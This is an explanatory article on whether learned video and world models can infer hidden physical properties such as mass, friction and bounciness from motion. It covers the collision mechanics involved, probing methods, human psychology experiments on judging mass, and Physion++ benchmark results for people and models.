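# Can learned world models infer hidden physical properties well enough to act safely?

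## How motion reveals what a picture cannot show

A hidden physical property is a quantity, such as mass, fill level, stiffness, friction or bounciness, that a single image does not show but that motion or contact can reveal. A photograph of a closed cardboard box shows its size, colour and place on the table, but not whether it is full of books or empty. A foam block and a steel block look alike under the same grey paint. People often infer these properties by watching how objects behave. *Physion++* (Tung, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a box that sinks into a couch cushion. Someone who sees this expects the box to be heavy even before lifting it.

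Robots and driverless cars need to infer physical properties they cannot see. A robot that lifts a full bottle with a grip suited to an empty one may drop it. Many such machines now rely on models that have learned from video how scenes change, and researchers in robotics, computer vision and psychology test whether these models make the same inferences as people. Judging the tests takes some elementary mechanics, because certain motions give no information about certain properties, and no model can infer those properties from those motions alone.

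### Bouncing, sliding and falling

Bounciness is the easiest property to read. Its usual measure is the coefficient of restitution, e: the speed at which a ball leaves the floor divided by the speed at which it arrives. A ball that falls from a height h lands at a speed of √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and a ball needs that same speed to rise to h again. Dividing the two speeds cancels g and leaves

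e = √(bounce height / drop height).

A ball that drops 1 m and bounces back to 64 cm has a coefficient of restitution (e) of 0.8, the square root of the ratio of the two heights. The value depends on the floor as well as the ball, since the same ball bounces less on carpet. Because only the ratio matters, an observer can calculate e without knowing the actual heights. Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models*, calculate it from image heights in real clips of bouncing balls where the camera faces the bounce squarely.

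Friction shows in how a sliding object slows down. In the standard simple model, the friction force is a fixed multiple μ, the coefficient of kinetic friction, of the force that presses the two surfaces together. On a level table that force equals the object's weight, mg. Newton's second law then gives a deceleration of

a = μmg/m = μg,

and the mass has dropped out. WebAssign's *Kinetic Friction*, a physics textbook section, carries the sum one step further: an object that starts at speed v slides a distance L = v²/(2μg). A heavy book and a light one with the same μ and the same starting speed stop at the same place. A video of a freely sliding object therefore contains nothing about its mass, however sharp the picture.

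Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PhysResponse* that a sliding object's deceleration determines only the product μg, not the friction coefficient μ itself. A deceleration of 1.96 m/s² fits μ = 0.2 on Earth and μ = 1.21 on the Moon. An observer on Earth knows g, but still needs the true size of something in the scene and the time between frames to calculate μ, because deceleration has units, unlike a ratio of bounce heights.

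Watching an object fall without air doesn't reveal its mass either. Gravity pulls on a body in proportion to its mass, so every body gains speed at the same rate. According to *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation* (2026), the free flight of a tumbling object determines its centre of mass and the ratios between its moments of inertia (its resistance to turning about different axes), but not its absolute mass. In air or water, the fall does depend on mass, but only through the drag coefficient divided by the mass. This is why a table-tennis ball lags behind a steel ball of the same size in a long drop.

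### Mass and collisions

Motion reveals mass when objects act on each other. Suppose a puck of mass m₁ slides at speed u head-on into a resting target of mass m₂, and the collision is elastic, meaning that total kinetic energy is conserved as well as total momentum. These two conditions determine both final speeds. The University of Texas' *One-Dimensional Collisions* derives a final speed of 2m₁u/(m₁ + m₂) for the target and (m₁ − m₂)u/(m₁ + m₂) for the puck, where a negative value means the puck rebounds.

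When a 1 kg puck moving at 2 m/s hits a target of m kg, the target leaves at 2·1·2/(1 + m) m/s, which is 2.0 m/s for a 1 kg target and 0.8 m/s for a 4 kg target. The puck stops when it hits the 1 kg target and rebounds from the 4 kg target at 1.2 m/s. The target then slides to rest on a floor that may be ordinary (μ = 0.2) or exceptionally grippy (μ = 1.25).

| Target | Speed after impact | Deceleration | Sliding distance | Sliding time |
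|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg, μ = 0.2 | 2.0 m/s | 1.96 m/s² | 1.02 m | 1.02 s |
| 4 kg, μ = 0.2 | 0.8 m/s | 1.96 m/s² | 0.16 m | 0.41 s |
| 1 kg, μ = 1.25 | 2.0 m/s | 12.3 m/s² | 0.16 m | 0.16 s |

A heavy target on an ordinary floor and a light target on a grippy one both slide about 16 cm, so someone who sees only where the target came to rest cannot tell which it was. Watching the slide settles the question, because the decelerations differ by a factor of six. From the resting position alone, the heavy target is still the better guess, since few floors grip as hard as μ = 1.25. Bayesian accounts of human judgement describe people as weighing such expectations against what they see.

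Bounciness can cause the same confusion. A 1.5 kg target that sticks to the puck also moves off at 0.8 m/s, exactly like the elastic 4 kg target. The puck's motion distinguishes the two cases, because it rebounds from the 4 kg target and travels along with the 1.5 kg one. But no view of the collision can give a mass in kilograms, only the ratio of the masses, because doubling both leaves every speed unchanged. In *PhysMind*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) rebuild a filmed scene as a simulation, and therefore assign one reference mass to each group of objects that contact has linked. Masses in separate groups have no common scale.

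Pushing an object can also reveal its mass, depending on the speed of the push. *PhyPush* (2026) describes pushing as a widely studied way for robots to probe objects. A slow, steady push only has to overcome friction, and the force it takes is μmg, which is about 19.6 N for both a 10 kg object with μ = 0.2 and a 4 kg object with μ = 0.5. According to *A Probabilistic Model for Planar Sliding of Objects with Unknown Material Properties* (2020), estimates from slow pushes can get the product of mass and friction nearly right and predict further slow pushes accurately, while the separate values are far off. If the robot lets go of the object while it is still moving, the free slide gives μ, and the push then gives the mass.

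All of this assumes that the observer knows how hard the push was. *PhysVLMM* (2026), which studies doors, drawers and other jointed objects, proves that watching alone does not identify an object's dynamics when the force is unmeasured. A light door under a gentle pull and a heavy door under a strong one can swing open in exactly the same way. A force gauge helps, but if the pull is constant, the door's inertia, damping, friction and spring stiffness can still be determined only up to a common factor. In the puck example, the puck's known mass and speed take the place of the gauge.

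How far an object dents indicates how soft it is, and how slowly a poured puddle spreads indicates how thick the liquid is. In one of the simulated scenes in *Physically Viable World Models* (Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues, 2026), a ball strikes a cup, and the amount of liquid inside affects how the cup moves and whether it spills. Some properties are hard to see on video. In the simulated pushing environment in *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an object's stiffness sets the height and duration of the force peak at contact but barely alters the motion that follows, so it is much easier to detect with a touch sensor than from video.

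### Three kinds of learned model

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change. In robotics, it commonly predicts the next state of the scene from the current state and an action. Engineers long made such predictions with hand-built physics simulators (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *Robotic Video World Models*). A simulator has an explicit entry for every object's mass and friction, but a learned model usually has none and learns about mass only if that helps with its training task. That task differs between the three kinds of model that researchers test most often.

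A latent predictive model predicts future internal representations, called "latent", instead of pixels. These representations are long lists of numbers that a network computes from the video. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained the best-known example, Meta's V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of internet video. During training, patches are removed from a clip. One network, the encoder, turns the remaining patches into representations, and a second network, the predictor, estimates the representations of the missing patches. The training target comes from a slowly updated copy of the encoder that sees the whole clip. If the copy were instead trained freely alongside the encoder, both could produce the same constant output for every video, which would score perfectly without learning anything.

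Predicting representations lets the model drop what is unpredictable, such as the position of every leaf on a tree, and keep what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object. To make the model useful for control, Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of robot video. This version, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the representation of the next frame from earlier frames and the robot's actions. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) uses the frozen encoder of a successor, V-JEPA 2.1.

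A video diffusion model generates video by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, usually guided by a text prompt or an opening image. To train it, developers add random noise of varying strength to real videos and have the network estimate that noise, minimizing the squared error. Most current systems work on a compressed version of the video and convert the result to pixels at the end. If the model also takes a robot's actions as input, it becomes a world model whose predictions a person can watch.

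A multimodal language model takes images or video as well as text and answers in text. It is trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, with pictures as part of the context. It can state the formula for friction, and its training text includes many sentences in which bowling balls are heavy and balloons are light. From such text it learns an appearance prior, which is an expectation about an object's properties based only on its look or category. This prior is usually right, but it is wrong for a hollow bowling ball. The other two kinds of model can also learn one from their training videos.

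### Probes and the four questions

None of these training tasks explicitly includes mass, so researchers must test whether a model has learned it. The standard tool is a probe, a small predictor trained to read a quantity from a frozen model's internal activations. For the puck example, a researcher would show the model many clips of collisions with targets of different mass, save the activations for each clip, fit the probe to predict the mass, and score its predictions on new clips. A common score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than predicting the average mass every time.

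A probe can mislead in both directions. A large one may work out the mass itself from positions and speeds that the model merely passed along, which is why many researchers prefer linear probes, those that only take a weighted sum of the activations. A linear probe, on the other hand, misses a quantity that the model stores in a more tangled form. A low score may also mean that the clips never contained the property. Four questions keep these possibilities apart:

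1. Recoverable: do the observations contain the property?
2. Recorded: does the model's internal state contain it?
3. Used: do the model's predictions depend on it as they should?
4. Safe: is the chosen action safe when the property is unknown?

A property is recoverable if a good estimator can infer it from the given observations, whether or not the tested model can. The mass ratio is recoverable from a video of the whole collision, but not from one that begins when the target is already sliding. When no formula can show whether a property is recoverable, researchers train an estimator directly on the observations. If the estimator succeeds, that proves the property is recoverable, but if it fails, a better one might still succeed. Tan and colleagues therefore treat their estimator as a reference level, not an upper limit.

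A model uses a property when its predictions depend on that property as the true physics does. Suppose a model must predict a collision after observing earlier ones that reveal the target's mass. The predicted exit speed should fall from 2.0 m/s for a 1 kg target to 0.8 m/s for a 4 kg target, a drop of 1.2 m/s. A model that predicts 2.0 and 1.7 m/s shows a quarter of the correct dependence. One that predicts 1.4 m/s for both shows none, even if a probe can read the mass from its activations without error. Tan and colleagues measure use with a ratio of this kind, and found that a model can record a property without using it or use it without recording it.

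Acting safely is a separate problem from estimating mass. Suppose a robot drives the 1 kg puck into the target on a table with μ = 0.2, with the edge 50 cm beyond the target. At 2 m/s, a 4 kg target stops in time and a 1 kg target goes over. A robot that doesn't know the mass can still act safely by striking at 0.7 m/s or less. In an elastic collision, even a very light target leaves at no more than twice the puck's speed, and at 1.4 m/s it stops just short of the edge. A robot that knows the mass exactly can still knock the target off if its friction estimate is wrong. Thorpe and colleagues list the sound responses to an unresolved property: estimate it, carry a range of possible values forward, gather more information, or give an answer conditional on the value.

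Predicted probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the events happen. For example, of all the shots that a system gives a 10% chance of going over the edge, about one in ten should do so. A safety filter checks a robot's planned action and, if it predicts failure, replaces the action with a fallback such as stopping. A system's false-safe rate is the share of failure-causing actions that it accepts as safe. If 200 shots would send the target over the edge and a filter passes 10 of them, its false-safe rate is 5%. A filter that blocks every shot has a rate of zero but leaves the robot useless, so the rate means little without the share of harmless actions that the filter also blocks.

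## People judging mass from collisions

To tell whether a model infers mass the way people do, we need to know how people do it, and psychologists have disputed that for more than forty years. They agree that adults who watch two objects collide can usually say which is heavier when the masses differ widely, but do worse when the masses are close. Adults also consistently overestimate the mass of the object that was moving first. Some researchers think these findings arise because people rely on a few rules of thumb that happen to work in many collisions. Others think people apply roughly correct mechanics to speeds they see imprecisely.

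### The standard task

In the standard experiment, a moving puck hits a resting target on a screen, the two separate, and the viewer says which was heavier. The psychologist Albert Michotte used displays like this to study how people see causes. Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths (2013), in *Reconciling Intuitive Physics and Newtonian Mechanics for Colliding Objects*, give the speeds after a head-on collision for any coefficient of restitution e. When a puck of mass m₁ arrives at speed u and the target of mass m₂ is at rest, they reduce to

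v₁ = u(m₁ − e·m₂)/(m₁ + m₂) for the puck, and

v₂ = u·m₁(1 + e)/(m₁ + m₂) for the target.

Conservation of momentum then gives the mass ratio directly from the three speeds:

m₁/m₂ = v₂/(u − v₁).

The ratio of the puck's mass to the target's can be calculated from their velocities, without knowing how bouncy the collision is. If a 1 kg puck hits a stationary target at 2 m/s and rebounds at 1.2 m/s while the target moves off at 0.8 m/s, the ratio is 0.8/(2 + 1.2) = 1/4, so the target is four times as heavy. The puck is the heavier object exactly when v₁ + v₂ > u, where u is the puck's velocity before the collision and v₁ and v₂ are the velocities of the puck and target after it. If the puck rebounds, v₁ is negative.

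In 1982, James Todd and William Warren found that viewers judged this ratio less accurately as collisions became less bouncy. This conflicts with the psychologist Sverker Runeson's proposal that people perceive the ratio directly, without any reasoning, which implies that bounciness should make no difference. When a puck struck a heavier target, many viewers called the puck heavier, a mistake now known as the motor-object bias.

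Sanborn and colleagues repeated both experiments and measured the bias by finding the puck-to-target mass ratio at which viewers chose each object as the heavier one equally often. For an unbiased viewer, this ratio would be 1. It was 0.91 for perfectly elastic collisions, too close to 1 to count as a reliable bias. It fell to 0.59 for e = 0.5 and 0.27 for e = 0.1, where the objects barely bounce. In that last case, viewers chose the puck more often until it was about a quarter as heavy as the target.

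### Two rules of thumb

Gilden and Proffitt (1989), in *Understanding Collision Dynamics*, explained such errors with two rules viewers use to judge mass. One is that the ball that ricochets, or glances off at the wider angle, is lighter, and the other is that the ball that moves faster after the collision is lighter. Each rule uses a single cue, and when the rules disagree, viewers follow the more striking cue.

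The equations show why these rules often work and where they go wrong. If the puck is heavier than the target, the target always leaves faster, so the speed rule gives the right answer. In an elastic head-on collision, however, the target also leaves faster when it is heavier than the puck but less than three times as heavy, and then the speed rule is wrong. The puck's rebound could correct the mistake, but it is often slow. A 1 kg puck that hits a 1.5 kg target at 2 m/s rebounds at only 0.4 m/s, while the target leaves at 1.6 m/s. With e = 0.1, the puck rebounds only from a target more than ten times its mass, so in most cases there is no rebound to correct the speed rule when it wrongly identifies the puck as heavier.

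Gilden and Proffitt tested the rules on glancing collisions, in which the balls scatter at angles. Each of 24 students judged 48 collisions, and in half of them a screen hid the incoming ball until contact. When the incoming ball was heavier, students were right 87% of the time if they saw the whole event and 94% if the approach was hidden. When it was lighter, they were right 60% of the time if they saw the whole event and 42% if the approach was hidden, which is worse than guessing. Gilden and Proffitt concluded that students who did not see the approach failed to notice the ricochet and used the speed rule instead, which was false for those collisions.

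In a second experiment, 12 students judged collisions in which the ricochet, the difference in exit speeds, both or neither stood out. They scored 83% when only one cue stood out and 77% when neither did. When both did, they scored 62%, because the two rules gave opposite answers. The lighter ball bounced back, while the heavier one left at about twice its speed. The students' ratings of how different the masses were followed the prominence of the cues rather than the true mass ratio.

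### The noisy Newton model

Sanborn and colleagues call their rival account "noisy Newton". It treats the viewer as someone who knows the laws of collision but sees speeds with some error, and who therefore has to weigh possible explanations by Bayes' rule:

p(S | O) = p(O | S)·p(S) / Σ p(O | S′)·p(S′).

O stands for the speeds as the viewer perceives them, and S for a possible state of the world, which consists of two masses, a bounciness and the true speeds. The prior p(S) is how plausible that state was beforehand, and p(O | S) is how likely it is to produce those perceptions. The sum in the denominator runs over all possible states and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model finds the probability that the puck is heavier by adding up the probabilities of all the states in which m₁ is greater than m₂.

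Under the priors, slow initial speeds are more likely than fast ones, light objects are more likely than heavy ones, and every bounciness from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The error in perceiving a speed grows roughly in proportion to the speed, as laboratory measurements of vision suggest. The prior on final speeds follows from the collision equations.

The effect of bounciness follows from the test described above, which compares v₁ + v₂ with u. Subtracting one from the other gives

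v₁ + v₂ − u = u(1 + e)(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂).

The further this number is from zero, the less likely a small error is to flip the answer. Reducing e from 1 to 0.1 shrinks the number by 45%, so the same imprecise eyesight causes more mistakes. Viewers' judgments therefore depend on e, even though e is irrelevant to the exact answer, and this can happen without any false belief about physics.

Expectations about speed can explain the motor-object bias. An observer who sees speeds imprecisely estimates them best by combining what they saw with what they expected, which here pulls every estimate towards zero. The pull is strongest where expectations are narrowest. Depending on the masses and the bounciness, the final sum v₁ + v₂ can be anything from −1 to 3 times the initial speed u, so expectations about the sum are looser than those about the initial speed. Suppose the masses are equal, the puck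 arrives at 3.18 cm/s and stops, and the target leaves at 3.18 cm/s. For illustration, suppose also that the viewer's error is 1 cm/s and that expectations follow bell curves centred on zero, with a spread of 3 cm/s for the initial speed and 5 cm/s for the final sum. The best estimates are then 3.18 × 9/10 = 2.86 cm/s before the collision and 3.18 × 25/26 = 3.06 cm/s after it. The final sum looks larger than the initial speed, so the puck looks heavier than it is.

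Sanborn and colleagues scored each account by how improbable it made the viewers' actual answers, so lower scores are better. For collisions with a resting target, noisy Newton scored 1,003, the two rules 1,258 and direct perception 1,462. The rules failed most clearly at e = 0.1, where viewers chose the puck more often as its true mass rose. The speed rule implies no such rise, because the two exit speeds become more alike as the puck gets heavier, which weakens the cue. Sanborn and colleagues showed that no setting of the two-rule model could reproduce the trend over the range of masses they tested.

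Noisy Newton also accounts for the effect of hiding the approach. Viewers who can't see the incoming speed fall back on the expectation that it was slow, which strengthens their bias towards judging the incoming ball to be heavier. Gilden and Proffitt's students did choose the incoming ball more often when the approach was hidden, which raised their scores when it was heavier and lowered them when it was lighter.

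There is also evidence for the rules. In *Heuristic judgment of mass ratio in two-body collisions* (1994), Gilden and Proffitt reanalysed data that Runeson and a colleague had collected, and found that ricochet and the ratio of exit speeds explained the basic pattern of answers. Both accounts can reproduce the main bias, so distinguishing them requires a situation in which their predictions differ.

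### Hiding one object after the collision

Sanborn (2014), in *Testing Bayesian and heuristic predictions of mass judgments of colliding objects*, made one object vanish at the moment of contact. The speed rule cannot be used in this case because it compares two exit speeds. If the puck vanishes, the viewer cannot see a ricochet either, so someone relying on the rules has to guess. If the target vanishes, the viewer can still use the ricochet rule. Noisy Newton can use whatever is visible, so it should do better than chance in both cases.

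Forty-two people each judged 180 collisions without feedback. The heavier object had 1.25 or 3 times the mass of the lighter one, and the coefficient of restitution, e, was 1 or 0.1. For some participants the object vanished by turning black against a black background, and for others the background changed to the object's colour, to check that the result did not depend on how the object vanished. Participants were right 62% and 68% of the time when the puck vanished, and 65% and 66% when the target did. All four scores were reliably above chance.

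Noisy Newton predicts that bounciness will bias mass judgments in opposite directions depending on which object stays visible, because a bouncier collision makes the target leave faster and the puck slower. When only the target was visible, people chose the puck as heavier more often in bouncy collisions, by 21 and 27 percentage points in the two display conditions. When only the puck was visible, they chose it less often in bouncy collisions, by 25 and 29 points.

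In elastic collisions where the puck had four-fifths of the target's mass and then vanished, about 85% of answers wrongly named the puck as heavier. The target left at 0.89 times the puck's incoming speed, which fits a heavier puck if the coefficient of restitution, e, is below about 0.78 and a lighter puck if it is above that. Participants could not work out which object was heavier because the display did not reveal e, but their answer was reasonable because most possible values of e implied a heavier puck.

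This result is strong evidence against the two rules as Gilden and Proffitt stated them, but it does not prove that people reason with Newton's equations. Sanborn tried three alternatives. In the first, people fill in the missing speed with its average value and then apply the two rules, but this still failed to match important features of people's answers. The other two matched the answers very well. One was a weighted sum of the visible speeds, with weights fitted to the answers, although nothing explains why people would have learned those weights. The other compared each collision with 50 remembered ones. When both objects stayed in view, the bias did not grow as bounciness fell, although it had in earlier experiments, and neither account predicted this.

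"The way humans do" is therefore a safer description of the answers people give than of how they reach them. People tend to judge the object that was moving first as heavier, make sensible judgments when part of the event is missing, and make most of their errors when the evidence is ambiguous.

### From watching to acting

A verbal judgement of "heavier" doesn't require anyone to act on it. Neupärtl, Tatai and Rothkopf (2020), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about objects' masses transfers to a visuomotor decision task*, tested whether people who have watched collisions then slide the objects with the right force. Their participants shot virtual pucks at a target 1 to 5 m away, as in curling, by holding down a button. The longer the press, the faster the puck left. A force F applied for a time T gives a puck of mass m the speed FT/m. Since the puck then slides L = v²/(2μg), the correct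 press is

T = m√(2μgL)/F,

which is proportional to the mass and to the square root of the distance.

The experiment had four phases, and Neupärtl and colleagues analysed the results of 16 people:

1. 50 shots with a puck of unknown mass, after which the screen went black so that nobody saw the outcome.
2. 200 shots in full view with two pucks that differed in mass and surface pattern.
3. 100 shots, again without seeing the outcome, with a new puck.
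4. A film of 24 collisions between the new puck and the two familiar ones, followed by 100 more unseen shots with the new puck.

Half the participants practised with pucks of 1.5 and 2.0 kg and then received a new one of 2.5 kg. The others practised with 2.0 and 2.5 kg and then received one of 1.5 kg. Nobody told the participants the masses. The filmed collisions were frictionless, so they showed the ratio of the masses but not how the new puck would slide. Practice with the familiar pucks gave participants the reference they needed to turn that ratio into a mass.

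When people could see the outcome, they missed by an average of 0.93 m, and their performance stabilized after about six shots. With the new puck, their average miss rose to 2.87 m. They pressed as if its mass were close to the average of the two familiar pucks, about 1.9 kg in one group and 2.2 kg in the other. Because sliding distance depends on the square of the speed, a press suited to 1.87 kg sends a 2.5 kg puck only 56% of the intended distance, and one suited to 2.19 kg sends a 1.5 kg puck more than twice as far as intended.

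After people watched the film, their average miss fell to 1.63 m, although nobody had yet seen the new puck slide. Everyone watched the film, so practice might explain part of the improvement. But practice alone would not explain why people with the heavier puck then pressed for longer, while those with the lighter one pressed more briefly. Watching collisions changed how long they pressed, in the direction that mechanics requires. Their average miss was still about 1.8 times that of people who could see their pucks slide.

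The shots also show some allowance for people's own imprecision. Longer presses vary more in length, so a long shot is more likely to go far past the target. Neupärtl and colleagues best explained the presses by assuming that people penalize a miss by the square of its size, which makes large errors especially undesirable, and they suggest that people may aim slightly short as a result. Overshooting did no damage, however, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people act when a mistake is dangerous.

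Before people had seen a puck slide, a rule that the press grows in proportion to distance fitted their presses slightly better than the square-root law did. After they had watched their own shots, the square-root law fitted clearly better. People therefore need feedback to learn or recall some of the physics they use in a new task.

### Mass in the brain and in infancy

If people use mass to plan actions, their brains should represent it in some form. Schwettmann, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher (2019), in *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain*, looked for this representation using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In each participant, they first located the areas of the parietal and frontal lobes that respond more when people predict how a tower of blocks will fall than when they judge the blocks' colours. They then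 trained a linear classifier to tell heavy objects from light ones by the pattern of activity in those areas, much as researchers train probes on a neural network's activations.

Participants watched short films of objects that looked the same but weighed 45 g or 90 g. The objects splashed into water, fell onto a pillow or faced a hairdryer, which moved only the light ones. The classifier learned to tell light from heavy using brain activity from two of these situations and was tested on the third. In a first group of six people, it was right 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In a second group of six, it was right 63% of the time, and 61% when they judged the objects' colour, so the brain registered mass even when people weren't asked to judge it.

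In the third experiment, blocks of aluminium, cardboard, plastic bricks or cork slid down a ramp and hit half a table-tennis ball, and 20 people predicted whether the ball would cross a line. Schwettmann and colleagues chose the materials so that heavy and light blocks came in both slippery and rough versions. A classifier trained on blocks with one level of friction identified heavy blocks with the other level 60% of the time. Across the three experiments, accuracy was above 50% in 31 of 32 people.

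The result shows that these areas carry information about mass that generalizes from one situation to another, but not how the brain obtained that information or whether its predictions depend on it. This is weaker evidence than Schwettmann and colleagues suggest for a mental physics engine, a system in the brain that simulates events from quantities such as mass. The classifier was right only about 60% of the time, with just two masses to distinguish, and a rule of thumb that labels an object heavy could produce the same signal.

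Infants begin to infer weight from sight in their first year. Petra Hauf, Markus Paulus and Renée Baillargeon tested 144 infants in *Infants Use Compression Information to Infer Objects' Weights* (2012). A first experiment showed that infants prefer to reach for the lighter of two boxes. The infants then saw two boxes that differed only in weight, resting on a platform of cotton wool, which a heavier box compresses more. Infants of 11 months reached for the lighter box if they had first discovered that the platform was soft. Infants of 9 months did so only if they had also handled the boxes and knew that the weights differed.

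By 12 months, infants also plan how much force to use based on an object's expected weight. In *Twelve-Month-Old Infants Anticipatorily Plan Their Actions According to Expected Object Weight*, Upshaw and Sommerville (2015) let infants handle a 70 g block and a 470 g block of different colours, then placed a block out of reach on a cloth they could pull. When the experimenters had secretly swapped the colours, infants trying to fetch the heavy block more often pulled too weakly and failed, because they had learned to expect a light block from its colour.

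### Where people go wrong

Adults do poorly on some problems that look no harder than a collision. Many expect an object whirled on a string to keep curving after its release, and a ball dropped by a moving carrier to fall straight down. Gilden and Proffitt describe a similar failure with rolling wheels. A wheel with its mass at the rim rolls down a slope more slowly than a solid one, while total mass and size make no difference. People tend to believe that total mass and size matter and that the distribution of mass does not, and even physics teachers and professors go wrong when they answer by intuition. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* contrasts such errors with people's often accurate predictions about billiard balls, pouring liquids and towers of blocks, and attributes the difference to the task, not the area of physics.

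When a moving object hits a stationary one, people tend to say that the moving object pushes harder, although in Newton's mechanics the two push on each other equally hard. *Towards a Pre-Newtonian Intuitive Physics of Object Collisions* argues that this belief is incompatible with a Newtonian mental model, however noisy, and that people instead think of a moving object as carrying an inner force, or impetus. This matters for explaining how people judge mass, but less for how accurately they judge it, since someone can be wrong about the forces and still pick the heavier object.

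Recent work mostly tries to combine simulation with rules of thumb. Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2023), in *Integrating heuristic and simulation-based reasoning in intuitive physics*, joined the two in one account. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics*, propose that people simulate until it takes too long and then switch to a rule of thumb. They showed 42 students pictures of cups holding marbles and asked how far each cup must tilt before a marble falls out. Students overestimated small angles and underestimated large ones. A noisy simulation reproduced the first error, and a weighted sum of four visible features, such as fill height and marble size, reproduced the second. Li and colleagues did not measure how long anyone's mental simulation took, but used the angle as a proxy by assuming that people imagine the cup turning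 at a constant speed.

Shen, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Overhang Tower*, found a similar shift in 81 people who built six-block towers that had to reach as far sideways as possible without falling. A noisy simulation fitted the early placements slightly better, and a neural network that judged stability from a picture fitted the later ones much better. That network is a far stronger shortcut than the two collision rules, because it was trained on 200,000 example towers and judged about 97.5% of new ones correctly. When people had only five seconds per block, they built more cautiously, reaching 1.32 units on average instead of 1.46, but their towers stayed up about as often. Shen and colleagues leave open whether the same shift occurs in collisions, where a viewer has to follow motion over time.

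## People and video models on the same prediction tests

In the collision experiments, people judged which of two objects was heavier. Researchers have since shown people and computer models the same videos and asked a more practical question, whether the red object will touch the yellow one. The videos come from two benchmarks, Physion and its successor Physion++. The answer depends mostly on visible shapes and positions in Physion, but in Physion++ it depends on a hidden property that the viewer must infer from earlier motion. A recent video model scores almost as well as people on Physion. On Physion++, people are right only about 60% of the time, which makes their accuracy a poor standard for judging models.

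### One trial of Physion++

Tung and colleagues made the Physion++ videos with a physics simulator, which let them change an object's mass, friction, bounciness or softness without changing how it looks. In one kind of trial, one domino in a row has a different texture to show that it is made of something else. The domino at the end of the row falls and starts a chain of collisions. How the textured domino moves when it is hit, or when it hits its neighbour, shows whether it is heavy or light.

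The dominoes have now fallen, leaving nothing to predict, so a curtain slides across the scene while the simulator sets them up in a new arrangement. When the curtain moves away, the textured domino is part of a new chain near a mat. One domino flashes red and the mat flashes yellow for two seconds. The objects move for a moment, the video stops, and the viewer has to say whether the domino that flashed red will touch the mat. If the textured domino is light, it will topple and pass the push along, but if it is heavy, it may stay upright and end the chain.

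The other eight scenarios work in a similar way. A stream of water or a rolling ball pushes an object, revealing its mass. An object bounces off a wall or onto a platform, slides down a ramp or across the floor, or lands on a hanging cloth that may be stiff or soft. Some scenarios need no curtain. For example, a block sliding down a ramp reveals its friction as it moves, and the viewer only has to predict the rest of the slide.

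The test contains 192 trials for each of the four properties, arranged in matched pairs. Both videos in a pair start the prediction phase with the same picture, but the property has a different value in each, and only one video ends in contact. A person or model judging by that picture alone would give both videos the same answer, get one right, and so score 50%, the same as guessing.

### What a human score of 60% shows

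Tung and colleagues recruited 200 people online, 50 for each property. Each person practised on four trials with feedback and then judged a few dozen without it. They were right 60% of the time on average.

The matched pairs give this number a precise meaning. Let a be the share of "yes" answers when the objects do touch, and b the share of "yes" answers when they don't. Half the trials are of each kind, so

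accuracy = (a + 1 − b)/2.

An accuracy of 60% means that a − b = 0.2, so people said "yes" 20 percentage points more often when contact was coming than when it wasn't. The starting pictures were identical, so the difference must come from the motion. People evidently recovered some information about the hidden property and used it, but perfect predictions would give a difference of 100 points.

The 200 participants gave 4,800 answers (24 each), so the standard error of their average score is under one percentage point, and chance doesn't explain the result. But the score alone isn't enough to tell why people did so badly. They may have misjudged the property, forgotten it during the rearrangement, or failed to work out its consequences in the new scene. The videos may also contain too little information for anyone to do much better, since nobody has shown that an ideal viewer could score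 90%. People may not have relied on what they saw before the curtain, either, because the objects also move briefly after it, and viewers could judge a sliding block's friction again from that motion. Tung and colleagues tested models, but not people, on videos without the early motion.

A model that scores 60% matches people but is still wrong on four trials in ten. Human-level accuracy on this test is therefore no reason to trust the model in a robot that must avoid knocking things over. People in a real kitchen can also move slowly or pick the object up, whereas the test allowed only a yes or no answer.

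Correlations show whether models find the same trials difficult as people do. Tung and colleagues split the participants into two halves and compared their average answers trial by trial, which gave a correlation of 0.37. Only six to eight people judged each trial, so each half's average came from three or four answers and was noisy. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction for this, puts the reliability of the whole group's average at 2 × 0.37/1.37 = 0.54. A model that captured people's underlying tendencies perfectly could then reach a correlation of about √0.54, or 0.73. The best model's correlation with people was 0.12, far below both 0.37 and 0.73.

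### Why the models of 2023 failed

*Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI systems that deal with the physical world, cites Physion++ scores of 53.4% for ALOE and 56.7% for SlotFormer. Both models break a video down into separate objects before predicting what happens. The scores are now out of date, but the control tests are still useful because they show at which step the models went wrong. Tung and colleagues ran each model on the normal video, on a version without the early motion that reveals the property, and on one that also showed the outcome.

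| Model | Normal video | Early motion removed | Outcome shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE | 53.4% | 52.5% | 55.5% |
| SlotFormer | 56.7% | 56.2% | 65.1% |
| MCVD (video diffusion) | 54.3% | 54.3% | 59.9% |
| DPI-Net (given exact 3D positions) | 60.2% | 57.5% | 92.2% |

Removing the early motion lowered each of the three video models' scores by less than one point, so the models made almost no use of it. Even when the video showed whether the objects touched (last column), SlotFormer's answers were right only 65% of the time, and ALOE's 55.5%. Because these systems could hardly report a visible contact, their low scores on the real test are little evidence about whether they could infer a hidden property. The scores are also slightly inflated, because Tung and colleagues trained a small network to turn each model's representations into a yes or a no, and reported its best test result from any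 stage of training.

DPI-Net received the exact position of every object from the simulator rather than from images, and in the normal condition it also received the true value of the hidden property. On mass trials, this value raised its accuracy from 60.1% to 75.9%, which shows that DPI-Net used mass. Tung and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to infer mass, but it didn't need to, because the value was one of its inputs. It did not use friction (52.5% with the true value, 54.7% without it) or bounciness (52.1% with, 52.4% without).

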